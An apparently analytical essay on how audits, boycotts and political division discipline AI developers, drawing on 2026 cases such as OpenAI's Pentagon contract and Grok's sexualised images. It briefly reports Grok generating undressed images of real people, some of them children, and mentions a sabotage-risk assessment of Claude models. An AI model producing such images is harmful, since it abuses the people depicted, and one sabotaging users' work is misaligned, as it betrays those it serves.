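A restaurant's kitchen stays much the same between inspections, but a frontier developer may replace its newest model before the inspector has finished writing. METR's stay at Anthropic lasted 78 days, while new versions of Claude Opus were arriving every 57 days on average. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the situation on 15 July, and adds that a month's delay now seems long. By the time METR published its review on 5 November, that description was 113 days old and Anthropic had since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The safety index appears about twice a year, or once every three models.

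Testing a model before release avoids the delay, but the test has to be short. In ten business days, METR could try Mythos 5.1 on only a handful of tasks, and it relied mainly on what the company told it.

An evaluator can keep its findings current for longer by examining models that aren't on sale yet. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR published the report about nine weeks after the assessment period ended, but the findings may have been less out of date than that delay suggests, because the systems it examined were ahead of the public ones.

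The other option is to grade the company's process. An inspector would ask who can stop a release, whether the company has ever set aside a failed test to meet a launch date, and how it decides that a model needs no further checks. The answers can stay true for several successive models. This fits the turnover theory, in which frequent releases do the least damage when buyers judge the company behind them.

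A process grade also goes out of date, but more slowly. Suppose each new model has a 10% chance of bringing a change, such as a new training method or the loss of key staff, that makes the old grade misleading. After three models, or about six months, there is a 73% chance that the grade still holds. After six models, or about a year, the chance is 53%, so a yearly audit would be too rare.

Graders could deal with this by stating in advance what would cancel the grade. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025 when it assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage people's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that its conclusion also applied to future models within a specified scope. A buyer could then ask whether the newest model was still within that scope. But the developer is usually the first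 to know when a model falls outside it and has the most to lose by announcing it, so somebody else would need the right to check.

A good process doesn't guarantee a safe product, because a developer can follow its testing manual exactly when the manual leaves out the danger that matters. Process grades also reward paperwork, which is easier to produce than safety. To find out whether a company takes its own manual seriously, an inspector would want to check how it spends its money and computing power. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that check halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

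## How AI customers reacted to two scandals in 2026

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI each did something in public that many people objected to. People could see both acts without an auditor, so in the deterrence condition the discovery probability was close to 1 and the delay was close to zero. Deterrence therefore depended on how much business each company would lose.

### The Pentagon dispute

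Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that the OpenAI case began with a demand on a competitor, Anthropic. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", potentially including surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If it refused, the Pentagon would end its contract and label it a national security risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

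President Trump then ordered every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that his company would supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. The contract was worth up to $200 million.

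Altman said the agreement included the limits Anthropic had asked for, such as a ban on domestic mass surveillance. Many ChatGPT users weren't persuaded. Calls to "Cancel ChatGPT" spread on Reddit and X, and some people posted guides to deleting an account and moving to Claude. Users couldn't inspect either company's terms, so all they had to go on was that Anthropic had refused and OpenAI had signed.

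Some users also had another motive for leaving. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that people on social media cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Trump. Users who left over the donation were punishing OpenAI for its politics, which have little to do with how carefully it tests its models.

### Why a surge in deletions can mean few lost users

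Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports figures from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, when Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store. On the following Monday, Claude's US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

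Yet ChatGPT's daily users in the US were only 2% below the previous week. Both figures can be true because very few people delete an app on any given day. If one user in 1,000 normally does, a 295% increase raises that to about four in 1,000. Deletions averaged three times their usual rate between 28 February and 3 March, so over those four days the app would have lost 12 users in 1,000 instead of four, an extra loss of 0.8%. If the normal rate were five times as high, the extra loss would be 4%, but Lee gives only the percentage increases, not the normal rate.

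Deletions are also an imperfect count of lost customers. Some people who deleted the app may have stopped using it months earlier, and others may have kept using ChatGPT in a web browser. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription. Visits to ChatGPT's US website fell 17% from the previous week, more than use of the app did. But Lee appears to compare a Sunday with a Monday, and people presumably use ChatGPT less for work at weekends.

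Claude's rise to first place is a poor measure of ChatGPT's losses because ChatGPT had a much larger audience. Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. If 1% of that audience had switched to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. The gap was smaller on other measures. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), which gives more detail from the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, shows ChatGPT had about seven times as many US users as Claude a few days before the dispute peaked. Even at that ratio, a loss too small to matter much to OpenAI would have been a large gain for Anthropic.

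### How much of the change was the boycott?

Claude was already becoming more popular before the dispute. In February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude ranked 42nd in the App Store before the advertisements and stayed in the top ten afterwards. But Lee's figures suggest that it was outside the top 20 on 22 February, in which case the dispute accounts for more of the climb.

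ChatGPT's share of daily US users had been falling for even longer. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of monthly briefs from another app-tracking firm, reports a drop from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. Fortune (2026) reports that visits to ChatGPT's website also fell in the last months of 2025. The table shows Apptopia's US figures over the course of the dispute. Each number is an app's share of daily users among the seven largest chatbot apps.

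| App | January 2026 | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 42% | 38.7% |
| Gemini | 25.2% | About 25% | About 25% |
| Grok | 15.2% | 15.3% | 13.5% |
| Claude | 1.5% | Nearly 4% | 10% |

Only the last day of February came after OpenAI's announcement, so March is the better month for judging customers' reaction. The number of people using Claude each day grew by 167%, and Apptopia's head of research said the change "looks like a step function, not a trend line". A sudden event like the dispute fits that description better than gradual product improvements do. In a brief a few weeks earlier, Apptopia had credited Claude's rise largely to a better product and advertising, citing a fall in Claude's churn (the proportion of users who stop using an app) from 55% in August to 36% in February. But the brief's latest figures were downloads for 1 March, so it couldn't yet show how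 many people used Claude during March.

ChatGPT's share fell from 42% to 38.7% in March, about the same drop as in February. Since the whole market grew by 5%, about 3% fewer people used the app each day. In April, according to Apptopia, its share fell only slightly, to 38.1%, while Claude's reached 13.1%. The dispute probably helped Claude a good deal, but any extra damage to ChatGPT is hard to distinguish from the decline already under way.

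Worldwide figures from the spring look worse for OpenAI. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* reports Sensor Tower's estimate that ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market for AI assistants in May, the first time its share was below half. Gemini had 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. By then, deletions of ChatGPT had fallen back to near their average.

Gemini had no part in the dispute. Its US downloads rose by 9% as the news came out, compared with an average daily rise of 2%, so a few of the people leaving ChatGPT may have chosen it. But its share of daily US users had already roughly doubled between August and February. TechRadar attributes Gemini's growth largely to its being built into Google's other products, such as Android and Search.

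An app's market share can fall even if no users leave it. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives the monthly user counts behind Sensor Tower's market shares: more than 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Each share appears to be one app's users divided by the sum of every app's users, which counts a person with two assistants twice. If 100 people use only ChatGPT and 25 of them start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share drops from 100% to 80% even though all 100 still use it.

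Other ways of counting give very different results. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate of visits to six chatbots in September. Counting visits gives more weight to people who use a chatbot often. By that count, ChatGPT was still far ahead of the others combined.

### What would isolate its effect

The best evidence would come from following the same people for several months to see who left ChatGPT, whether they had been paying, and whether they came back. Apptopia did something similar for people who tried a second app. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days, whereas Claude users who downloaded ChatGPT spent more time in Claude. But these averages cover only people who opened the app on a given day, so they leave out anyone who quit ChatGPT altogether.

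Even with better data, researchers would need to estimate what would have happened without the dispute. They could compare the US with countries where few people heard about it. Suppose ChatGPT lost 3% of its users in the US and 2% in those countries. If nothing else differed, the boycott would account for the extra one percentage point. But the Super Bowl advertisements also reached mainly Americans, so researchers would mistakenly attribute losses caused by the advertisements to the Pentagon contract. They could reduce this problem by comparing Americans who had seen the advertisements with those who hadn't, or by comparing places with different politics.

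They would also have to ask customers why they left. Otherwise, even a perfect estimate of the boycott would count customers who worried about military AI together with those who objected to Brockman's donation.

### OpenAI's business after the boycott

OpenAI missed its own targets for users and revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in* names competition as a key factor. The boycott could have affected only the last month of that quarter. Revenue then rose from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to Gizmodo. It rose by 50% in the third, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

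The Next Web put OpenAI's annualized revenue in the spring at $25 billion and its paying subscribers at 50 million. By the end of November, annualized revenue had reached $50 billion. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November, up 200 million in two months. OpenAI might have grown even faster without the boycott, but any losses were small compared with its growth.

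If customers who brought in 1% of OpenAI's revenue had left for a year over the Pentagon contract, the company would have lost $250 million in revenue at its spring rate. That is more than the maximum the Pentagon had agreed to pay, so signing would have reduced OpenAI's revenue overall unless the contract led to more government work. But fewer than one in twenty ChatGPT users were paying subscribers, so losing 1% of users could have reduced revenue by much less than 1%.

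Anthropic kept most of the users it gained. Apptopia reports that Claude's share of daily US users peaked at 16.6% in July and was still 14.4% in August, although its downloads had fallen 57% from their March high. New models and advertising may explain why those users stayed. Still, the dispute shows that a public refusal can win customers for a smaller company, a gain that the deterrence condition leaves out.

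### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has its own app and can post on X, Musk's social network. Around the turn of the year, users began asking it to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Some of the resulting images showed children. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*, cites the researcher Genevieve Oh, who analysed what Grok posted on X over 24 hours. Oh found about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or digitally undressed people, compared with an average of 79 an hour on the five other leading websites for such images.

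Grok became more popular during the scandal. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that daily downloads rose from around 500,000 in late December to almost a million in early January, as the news broke. Grok's share of daily US users rose from 12.0% in December to 15.2% in January. The coverage may have attracted both people who wanted such images and people who were merely curious.

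On 9 January, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers. The British government called this "insulting" to victims because it turned creating unlawful images into a premium service. A week later, Landers, Cuevas and Craig reported that X would block such images in places where they were illegal, but that Grok's image app was still producing explicit ones. By then Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had banned the chatbot, and Britain and Canada had opened investigations.

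Grok's downloads then fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to Social Media Today's summary of a Wall Street Journal report based on data from AppMagic, another tracking firm. The number of users also fell, but more slowly. Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026), using data from the web analytics firm Similarweb, reports that the app's daily users fell by 12.5% worldwide and 15.6% in the US between March and April.

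### Why Grok's users left

This fall was probably not a punishment for the images. Disgusted users had reason to leave in January, when the images were widely covered in the news, but the app's share of US users was higher in both January and February than in December. Churn was also about 36% in February, seven percentage points lower than in August. Some people probably did leave in disgust, but more new users joined.

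The loss of the feature explains the timing better. If Grok had a million downloads a day until 9 January, about 11 million of January's 20 million would be left for the other 22 days. That is 500,000 a day, the same rate as before the scandal, which is what one would expect if the surge ended when free users could no longer make images. The two sets of figures come from different firms, so the match may be partly luck. xAI had restricted all image generation, so some of the people who lost interest may have wanted only harmless images.

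But by April, downloads averaged only about 277,000 a day, little more than half the December rate. If the images had brought people in and the restriction had sent them away, downloads should have returned to their old level and stayed there, so something else must have pushed them lower.

Fading novelty could explain part of the decline. Apptopia found that, across AI apps, half of casual users dropped off each month. At that rate, only one in eight of the casual users who arrived in January would have remained in April. Grok's daily US users fell another 28.2% between April and June, while heavy users made up a growing share of those who remained, so the users leaving were mainly casual ones. That fits boredom well, but it would also fit the departure of people who had occasionally used Grok to make pictures.

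But boredom with Grok doesn't explain why fewer new people tried it than before the scandal. Claude and Gemini were gaining users quickly, and several of xAI's leading engineers had left by March, when Musk said the company "was not built right first time around". Some potential users may have stayed away because of Grok's bad reputation. The national bans must have reduced downloads directly, but they can't explain the fall in the US. When xAI released a new model in August, US downloads rose by 16.6% in a month, so at least some people would still try Grok if they thought it had improved.

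On this evidence, the restriction and fading curiosity probably ended the surge, and stronger competitors then drew people away. Disgust may have contributed, but there is little sign of it in the figures. A better test would compare people who had used Grok to make images with those who had only asked it questions. If the restriction drove users away, most of those who left would have been image-makers. Disgust should have affected both groups, and probably those who only asked questions more.

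If the restriction was the main cause, Grok's users penalised xAI for removing a harmful feature rather than for offering it. That would give other developers a commercial reason to keep such features for as long as governments allow them.

### How the two cases compare

The Pentagon contract didn't change how ChatGPT worked. Users who left did so over their values, and switching was easy because Claude could do most of the same jobs and had recently added a way to import what another chatbot remembered about them. Grok did what its users asked, and the people it hurt were those in the photographs, many of whom had no account to cancel.

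ChatGPT's users were therefore more willing to act over a contract whose effects nobody had yet seen than Grok's users were over abuse with thousands of real victims. This doesn't prove that people care more about military contracts than about abuse, because the two groups of customers are different. According to Apptopia, 82% of Grok's weekly users were men, compared with about half of ChatGPT's. People who disliked Musk may also have avoided Grok from the start, in which case they couldn't quit in protest.

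The Grok case resembles pollution, where publicity about harm to outsiders cost firms little beyond their legal penalties. By contrast, the ChatGPT boycott shows that at least some AI customers will give up a product that works well for them. The effect on the developer depends on how many stay away. The developer in the earlier examples has a quarterly rent of 100 and a possible saving of 20. If discovery is certain and immediate, a permanent loss of 1% of its rent is enough to deter it when δ is 0.95, and a loss of 4% is enough when δ is 0.8. A boycott like the one in March could cause losses of that size if the people who leave are paying customers and don't come back.

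But those thresholds apply only to conduct that everyone hears about at once. Neither scandal involved a hidden defect that harmed the buyers themselves, such as a flaw in generated code or a chatbot's bad medical advice. If misconduct had only a 5% chance of being discovered, the loss would have to be 20 times as large to deter it, even if discovery were immediate. So the boycott doesn't show whether customers would deter a developer from secretly skipping a test.

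### Business customers

Neither scandal shows how businesses react when an AI product leaks their data or breaks down in the middle of their work. App downloads don't measure this, because companies mostly buy AI through contracts or pay according to how much their own software uses it. To find out, researchers would need a failure with a known date and records of what customers spent before and after it. They could then compare affected customers with similar unaffected ones.

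Grok's sales to large organisations are the nearest substitute, though not a very good one. The Next Web's *Grok’s federal stall is undercutting SpaceX’s IPO growth story* cites a Reuters report that US agencies were not adopting Grok as they were competing products, despite a September 2025 agreement to supply them. Social Media Today says Grok was also far behind in corporate use. Buyers may have been worried about the images or about earlier incidents in which Grok praised Hitler, but they may simply have found the other models better. The Pentagon, at least, wasn't put off. In the same week that three countries banned Grok, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would start using it.

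Customers' reaction to weak performance is easier to see. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and 20% lower than the company had hoped. Landymore reports that insiders blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, after which customers hadn't increased their spending. Forlini (2026) also links the slowdown to the model in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Buyers could judge the model by trying it on their own work, and OpenAI's growth stalled within weeks.

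## Customers divided by politics

People who try a disappointing model on their own work will mostly agree that it is disappointing, but they may well disagree about whether its developer should supply the military, what a chatbot should refuse to discuss, or how much regulation the industry needs. A developer's decision on such a question can drive away some customers and attract others.

The economic models described so far mostly assume that all customers want the same thing. *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (Bar-Isaac and Deb, 2014) considers a seller with two audiences that want opposite things. Reputation can help or hurt this seller, depending on how much each audience can see of what the other gets.

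### A seller with two audiences

In each period of the model, the seller does two jobs. It can do each job the left audience's way, the right audience's way, or as a compromise. Both audiences care about both jobs. For each job, an audience pays 1 if it expects the seller to do the job its way, m (between 0 and 1) if it expects a compromise, and nothing if it expects the seller to do the job the opposite way.

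Each seller is naturally left or naturally right, and only the seller knows which. Working in its natural way costs a seller nothing, a compromise costs c per job, and working in the opposite way costs C, which is at least as much as c. A seller with no future business to protect always works in its natural way, and the two audiences together pay it 2.

When both audiences see both jobs, the seller can do better than that. Suppose a compromise is worth 0.8 to each audience and costs 0.3, working in the opposite way costs 0.5, and δ is 0.95. A seller that compromises on both jobs receives 1.6 from each audience and keeps 2.6 after costs. If it ever went back to its natural way, both audiences would learn its type and stop expecting compromises, so it has a reason to continue. This works whenever

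c ≤ δ(2m − 1).

A compromise therefore has to be worth more than half as much to each audience as getting its own way.

Now suppose the left audience sees only the first job and the right audience sees only the second. A naturally left seller has no reason to compromise on the first job, because it can please the left audience for free without the right audience finding out. In equilibrium, both types of seller do the first job the left way and the second job the right way. The audiences foresee this, so each pays only for the job it sees. The seller receives 2, spends 0.5 on the job that doesn't come naturally, and keeps 1.5.

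Reputation has made this seller worse off. It would earn 2 by always working in its natural way, but the audiences wouldn't trust it to do so, because a seller that one audience trusted could win over the other as well by changing how it did a single job. In this example, that change would have to cost at least 38, instead of 0.5, to remove the temptation.

A developer that sells chatbots to the public and classified systems to the military is in a similar position. Its users see the chatbot, and the military sees its own contract, as with OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Judging by the model, such a developer could gain by publishing the contract's terms, or by letting someone both sides trust read them, but only if the terms were a compromise that both sides valued.

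Some customers care only about what they receive themselves, such as a company that buys a coding tool and has no opinion on military contracts. Bar-Isaac and Deb found that a seller with customers like this may give each side what it wants, even when everyone can see it doing so.

A seller can also give up one of its audiences. In the example, a seller that openly served only its natural side would earn 2 instead of 1.5. A seller that needs both sides may not want too strong a reputation with either. Bar-Isaac and Deb (2014), in *What is a good reputation?*, point out that a stronger reputation doesn't always pay more when audiences differ. *Horizontal reputation*, a later theory paper, cites Bouvard and Levy's finding that a certifier that must attract both sellers and buyers makes the most profit with a middling reputation for accuracy. A developer that needs both cautious and impatient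 customers might likewise prefer not to be known as the most careful company in the industry.

### How the same news can move people in opposite directions

The two audiences in that model want different things, but customers who want the same thing can also draw opposite conclusions from one event. *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), by the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro, shows this for people who are unsure whether a news source is accurate. A person has reason to think better of the source when it reports something they already thought likely.

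Suppose an accurate source is right 90% of the time and a poor one 50% of the time, and two readers think a newspaper is equally likely to be either. The newspaper then reports that a certain AI model is dangerous. If both readers reason correctly from their prior beliefs, the one who already thought the model 80% likely to be dangerous will now put the chance that the newspaper is accurate at 60%, and the one who thought it 20% likely will put that chance at 34%.

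Customers can judge a developer the same way. When Anthropic refused to let the military use its models without limits, people who already thought AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons could take the refusal as a sign of good judgement, and those who thought the danger exaggerated as a sign of poor judgement.

This also affects how people respond to accusations against a developer. Suppose the same newspaper reports that the developer skipped its safety tests. Someone who had thought this 20% likely should now think it 37% likely, and someone who had thought it 80% likely should now think it 90% likely. Only the second person is nearly certain, and people that suspicious may never have bought from the developer. So a correct public report can still leave many of the developer's customers unconvinced.

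In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, news sources slant their reports toward what readers already believe because this makes the sources look accurate. They do this less when readers are likely to learn the truth from elsewhere. Politics should therefore have less effect on how customers judge faults they see for themselves, such as a programmer's files disappearing. But independent evidence about rare dangers may not arrive for years, and until then people can keep their initial opinion of the developer.

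### When most customers object but the company loses little

Political disagreement changes the share of its reputational rent that a developer loses, which is s in the deterrence condition. For example, a developer with a quarterly rent of 100 could save 20 by doing something controversial that everyone finds out about at once. The 60% of customers who object cut their spending by 10%, which costs the developer 6 a quarter. The other 40% approve, and the table shows what happens if they spend more. The last two columns give the present value of the change if it is permanent.

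| Extra spending by customers who approve | Net change per quarter | Worth today if δ = 0.95 | Worth today if δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | −120 | −30 |
| 10% | −2 | −40 | −10 |
| 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | +2 | +40 | +10 |

At a δ of 0.8, the objectors alone would deter the developer, since it would lose 30 to save 20. If the supporters react just as strongly, it loses only 10 and goes ahead, although most of its customers object. But the result depends on how long each group's reaction lasts. If the objectors stay away for good and the supporters spend more for only one quarter, the developer loses 26, which is enough to deter it.

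Most chatbot subscribers can't reward a developer by buying a second subscription, so much of the reward has to come from new customers. That favours small companies, which have more non-customers to win over. In a hypothetical market of 100 people, 60 object to something a company does and 40 approve, with the same split among its customers. One in ten of the customers who object leaves, and one in fifty of the non-customers who approve joins. A company with 50 customers would lose 3 and gain 0.4. A company with 10 customers would lose 0.6 and gain 0.72, so it would come out slightly ahead. Anthropic was in the smaller company's position when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

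This kind of offset happens only when some people approve of what the developer did. Nobody rewards a developer because its agent deleted their files, but weak safeguards against misuse may please customers who think AI companies are too restrictive, and an early release may please those who want their country to win the AI race. Political division is therefore most likely to weaken the penalty for conduct that endangers third parties, and evidence from other industries suggests that this penalty is already small.

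### What Americans think of the developers

The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the most visible brands in the United States. In 2024, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Axios reports that the gap had grown to 12 points by 2026. OpenAI ranked 68th, while Anthropic ranked 15th with a gap of 1 point.

The gap also grew for other companies involved in AI, including Nvidia, Meta and X, so OpenAI's conduct probably explains only part of the change. Among Republicans, 44% said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Democrats were more likely to expect AI to harm their careers, by 40% to 32%. Axios suggests that President Trump's support for the industry may have reassured some Republicans.

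Anthropic's small partisan gap in the poll is more surprising, because its refusal had angered the Trump administration earlier that year. That could have made the company more popular with Democrats and less popular with Republicans. Many people may not have followed the dispute, or the refusal may have cancelled out an earlier gap in the other direction.

Axios reported that companies with smaller gaps between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings generally had better overall scores. But taking sides doesn't necessarily lower a company's overall score. If a company that both parties rated equally gained 6 points among Republicans and lost 6 among equally numerous Democrats, it would have a 12-point gap but the same average.

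Anthropic's much better reputation among the general public has not been enough to give it more users than OpenAI. ChatGPT led in every age group in Pew's survey from early 2026, and it still had far more users than Claude after the Pentagon dispute.

Party differences in AI use at work run opposite to the differences in opinion. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) uses Gallup surveys of 17,369 American workers. In the last quarter of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly, up from 13.2% and 9.6% in the spring of 2024.

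Politics doesn't seem to be the reason Democrats used AI more often than Republicans. Over the whole period, Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely to be frequent users. Once Bloom and Makridis allowed for education, the difference fell to 0.8 points and was no longer statistically significant. About 57% of the Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of the Republicans. Among people with similar backgrounds, occupations and industries, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely to be frequent users. Jobs evidently affected AI use more than party did. But Gallup asked about AI in general, so Democrats and Republicans could still have preferred different developers.

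### What happened to sales of other products

Sales records from other industries are a better guide to whether people act on their politics. In July 2020, Robert Unanue, the chief executive of the Latin American food brand Goya, praised President Trump at the White House. Critics called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters called for a "buycott", which meant buying Goya's products to support the company. Goya seemed especially vulnerable to a boycott. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* (2023), it had the most Democratic customers of 300 leading grocery brands, judging by where the customers lived.

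Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu (2022), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, found that Goya's sales rose by 22% overall and by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. Latinos, who were Goya's core customers and tended to be Democrats, didn't significantly reduce their purchases. However, SciTechDaily reports that a modest boycott effect lasted up to eight weeks in heavily Democratic counties.

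News coverage was a poor guide to how customers responded. Kellogg Insight notes that more than 1,500 stories had Goya in the headline, but only 18 of them mentioned the buycott. An AI developer's managers who relied on headlines might similarly overestimate how many customers they would lose. That could make them more careful than the sales figures justify, at least until they had been through a boycott and seen how little it reduced sales.

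Bud Light, an American beer, did much worse. In April 2023 it worked with a transgender influencer on a social media post, and conservatives called for a boycott. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) found that sales fell by 28% over the next three months, and by more in Republican counties than in Democratic ones. The trade journal Brauwelt puts the lost revenue in 2023 at more than $1 billion.

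The largest estimate concerns Tesla. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, bought Twitter in October 2022, and later campaigned for Trump and worked in his administration. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly car registrations in counties with different shares of Democratic voters. Tesla's sales grew faster in more Democratic counties until October 2022, after which the trend reversed.

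To estimate how many sales Tesla lost, the researchers needed to know what it would have sold without Musk's politics. One of their two methods assumed that the earlier trend would have continued. Relative to that trend, monthly Tesla sales in an entirely Democratic county fell by about 0.2 cars per 10,000 vehicles each month, compared with an entirely Republican one. By April 2025, 30 months later, the shortfall had grown to almost six Teslas a month per 10,000 vehicles. Sales of other electric and hybrid cars rose by nearly the same amount, which suggests that most of the lost buyers chose a competitor's car.

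The other method compared Tesla with those competing cars, assuming that each lost Tesla sale went to one of them. The two methods gave estimated losses of 1.02 million and 1.26 million cars by April 2025, or about 40–45% of the sales Tesla would otherwise have made.

The exact size of the loss is uncertain. Tesla also had few new models and more competitors in this period. If those competitors appealed especially to Democrats for reasons unrelated to Musk, some of the loss attributed to him would be due to ordinary competition. But competition alone doesn't easily explain why the trend in Democratic counties reversed so soon after Musk bought Twitter.

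The Tesla study also shows that a leader's popularity can do little for the company. Between August 2021 and March 2025, the share of Republicans with a positive view of Musk rose from 30% to 75% in NBC polls. Yet in a 2025 survey, only 3% of Republican voters called Musk a reason to own or consider a Tesla, while 7% called him a reason not to. Among Democratic voters, 71% said Musk was at least part of the reason they wouldn't have one. Republicans were already less interested in electric cars, so their approval of Musk did little for Tesla.

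### Why some of the effects lasted

Most boycotts seem to fade quickly. MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023) quotes Liaukonyte, who found that the reactions against Goya and Spotify rose and fell within two or three weeks. Neither had a lasting effect on sales or new accounts. Spotify is the closer comparison for a chatbot, because customers subscribe by the month and can switch to a similar service. According to Penn Today's *Bud Light boycott still hammers local distributors one year later*, Maurice Schweitzer of the Wharton School considers Bud Light's lasting losses a break from decades of mostly ineffective boycotts.

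The cases differ in how easily customers could find a substitute. The Goya boycott affected its beans, which other brands also sell, more than its adobo seasoning, which has fewer equivalents. A Bud Light drinker could order another light beer, and by 2022 a Tesla buyer had many other electric cars to choose from.

A product's visibility may matter too. As Tuchman told Kellogg Insight, nobody knows what brand of beans a family buys. But friends can see what someone drinks in a bar, and neighbours can see what car they drive. Owning a Tesla could therefore become embarrassing for a Democrat in a way that buying Goya beans could not.

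Bud Light also lacked a group of supporters to make up for the customers it lost. Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) attributes this partly to the statement the company's US chief executive made in response. Brauwelt adds that Bud Light's customers were more politically divided than those of Modelo, Corona and Heineken. A company with such customers needs a response that both sides can accept, but Bar-Isaac and Deb's model implies that it would do better to choose a side if each side values that response less than half as much as getting its way.

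Tesla's case differed from the others in that Musk gave people new reasons to object for more than two years, whereas Unanue made one set of remarks. The estimated effect on Tesla kept growing. Trying Goya beans for a week as a protest is also easy, but few people would buy a car to support its maker. And a driver who has bought another company's car won't shop for another for years.

Three brands are too few to separate these explanations, and researchers probably study unusual boycotts more than ordinary ones. Still, chatbots seem to combine features of all three cases. A dissatisfied user can switch as easily as a beer drinker can, but people mostly use chatbots in private, so friends are less likely to notice which one they use. Supporters can also try a rival's app for free, which makes a buycott easy to join and to forget. The effect of a single incident would therefore probably fade,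 but a developer that stayed in political conflict for years could lose customers for much longer.

Losing many customers over politics might still do little to make a developer more careful. The Tesla buyers who left were objecting to Musk's politics, and his purchase of Twitter hadn't made the cars less safe. Customers can deter an unsafe release only if they react more strongly to a careless developer than to a careful one with the same politics. If they mainly punish the politics, a developer can win them back by changing its public statements without changing its testing.

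### Do business buyers take sides?

Anthropic gets about 80% of its revenue from usage-based sales to businesses, so the politics of its business customers matter more to it than those of individual subscribers. Losing 1% of those sales would cost it about as much as losing 4% of all its other revenue.

Little direct evidence shows how business buyers react to a developer's politics. The Gallup data suggest that people's use of AI at work depends mostly on their education and their jobs, which is consistent with companies choosing tools for practical reasons. Many workers also use whatever their employer provides. But these data can't show whether a conservative business owner avoids Claude or a liberal one avoids ChatGPT.

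A large company has reasons to keep politics out of its choice of AI developer. Its staff and customers usually include people from both parties, and switching models means retesting its software. But employees may object to a supplier, as they sometimes do to their own company's contracts. A small firm may follow its owner's opinions. Researchers could test whether politics affects business buyers by comparing how much firms in Democratic and Republican areas spent on each developer before and after the Pentagon dispute, allowing for each firm's size and industry. If buyers ignored politics, the two groups' spending should have changed by similar proportions.

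Businesses could also respond to politics without having political views. A firm that sells to the government may drop a developer because it fears losing its government contracts. In sales data, this would look like a partisan boycott, although the firm would be reacting to a powerful customer.

### When the government is a customer

A government can be both a customer and a political opponent, and its reaction can affect far more than its own purchases. Suppose a developer refuses a government demand to remove a safeguard. The refusal wins it public support worth 3 a quarter and loses it government work worth 2, so it gains 1. If the government then persuades or orders its contractors to stop using the developer, and their business is worth another 4, the developer loses 3 a quarter instead.

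In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic lost its place in federal agencies for keeping limits that many members of the public supported. Deterrence usually works by punishing carelessness, but here the customer punished the developer for being too careful. A reputation for firm safeguards can therefore be worth more with one audience than with another, as in Bar-Isaac and Deb's model.

The government may also know much more than the public about what it has bought, because classified use shows it parts of the developer's work that ordinary customers never see. In that situation, neither side can trust a compromise. An inspector with the right security clearance could tell the public whether the developer had kept its promised limits. But if the inspector worked for the same government that wanted the limits removed, sceptical customers would have little reason to believe the answer.

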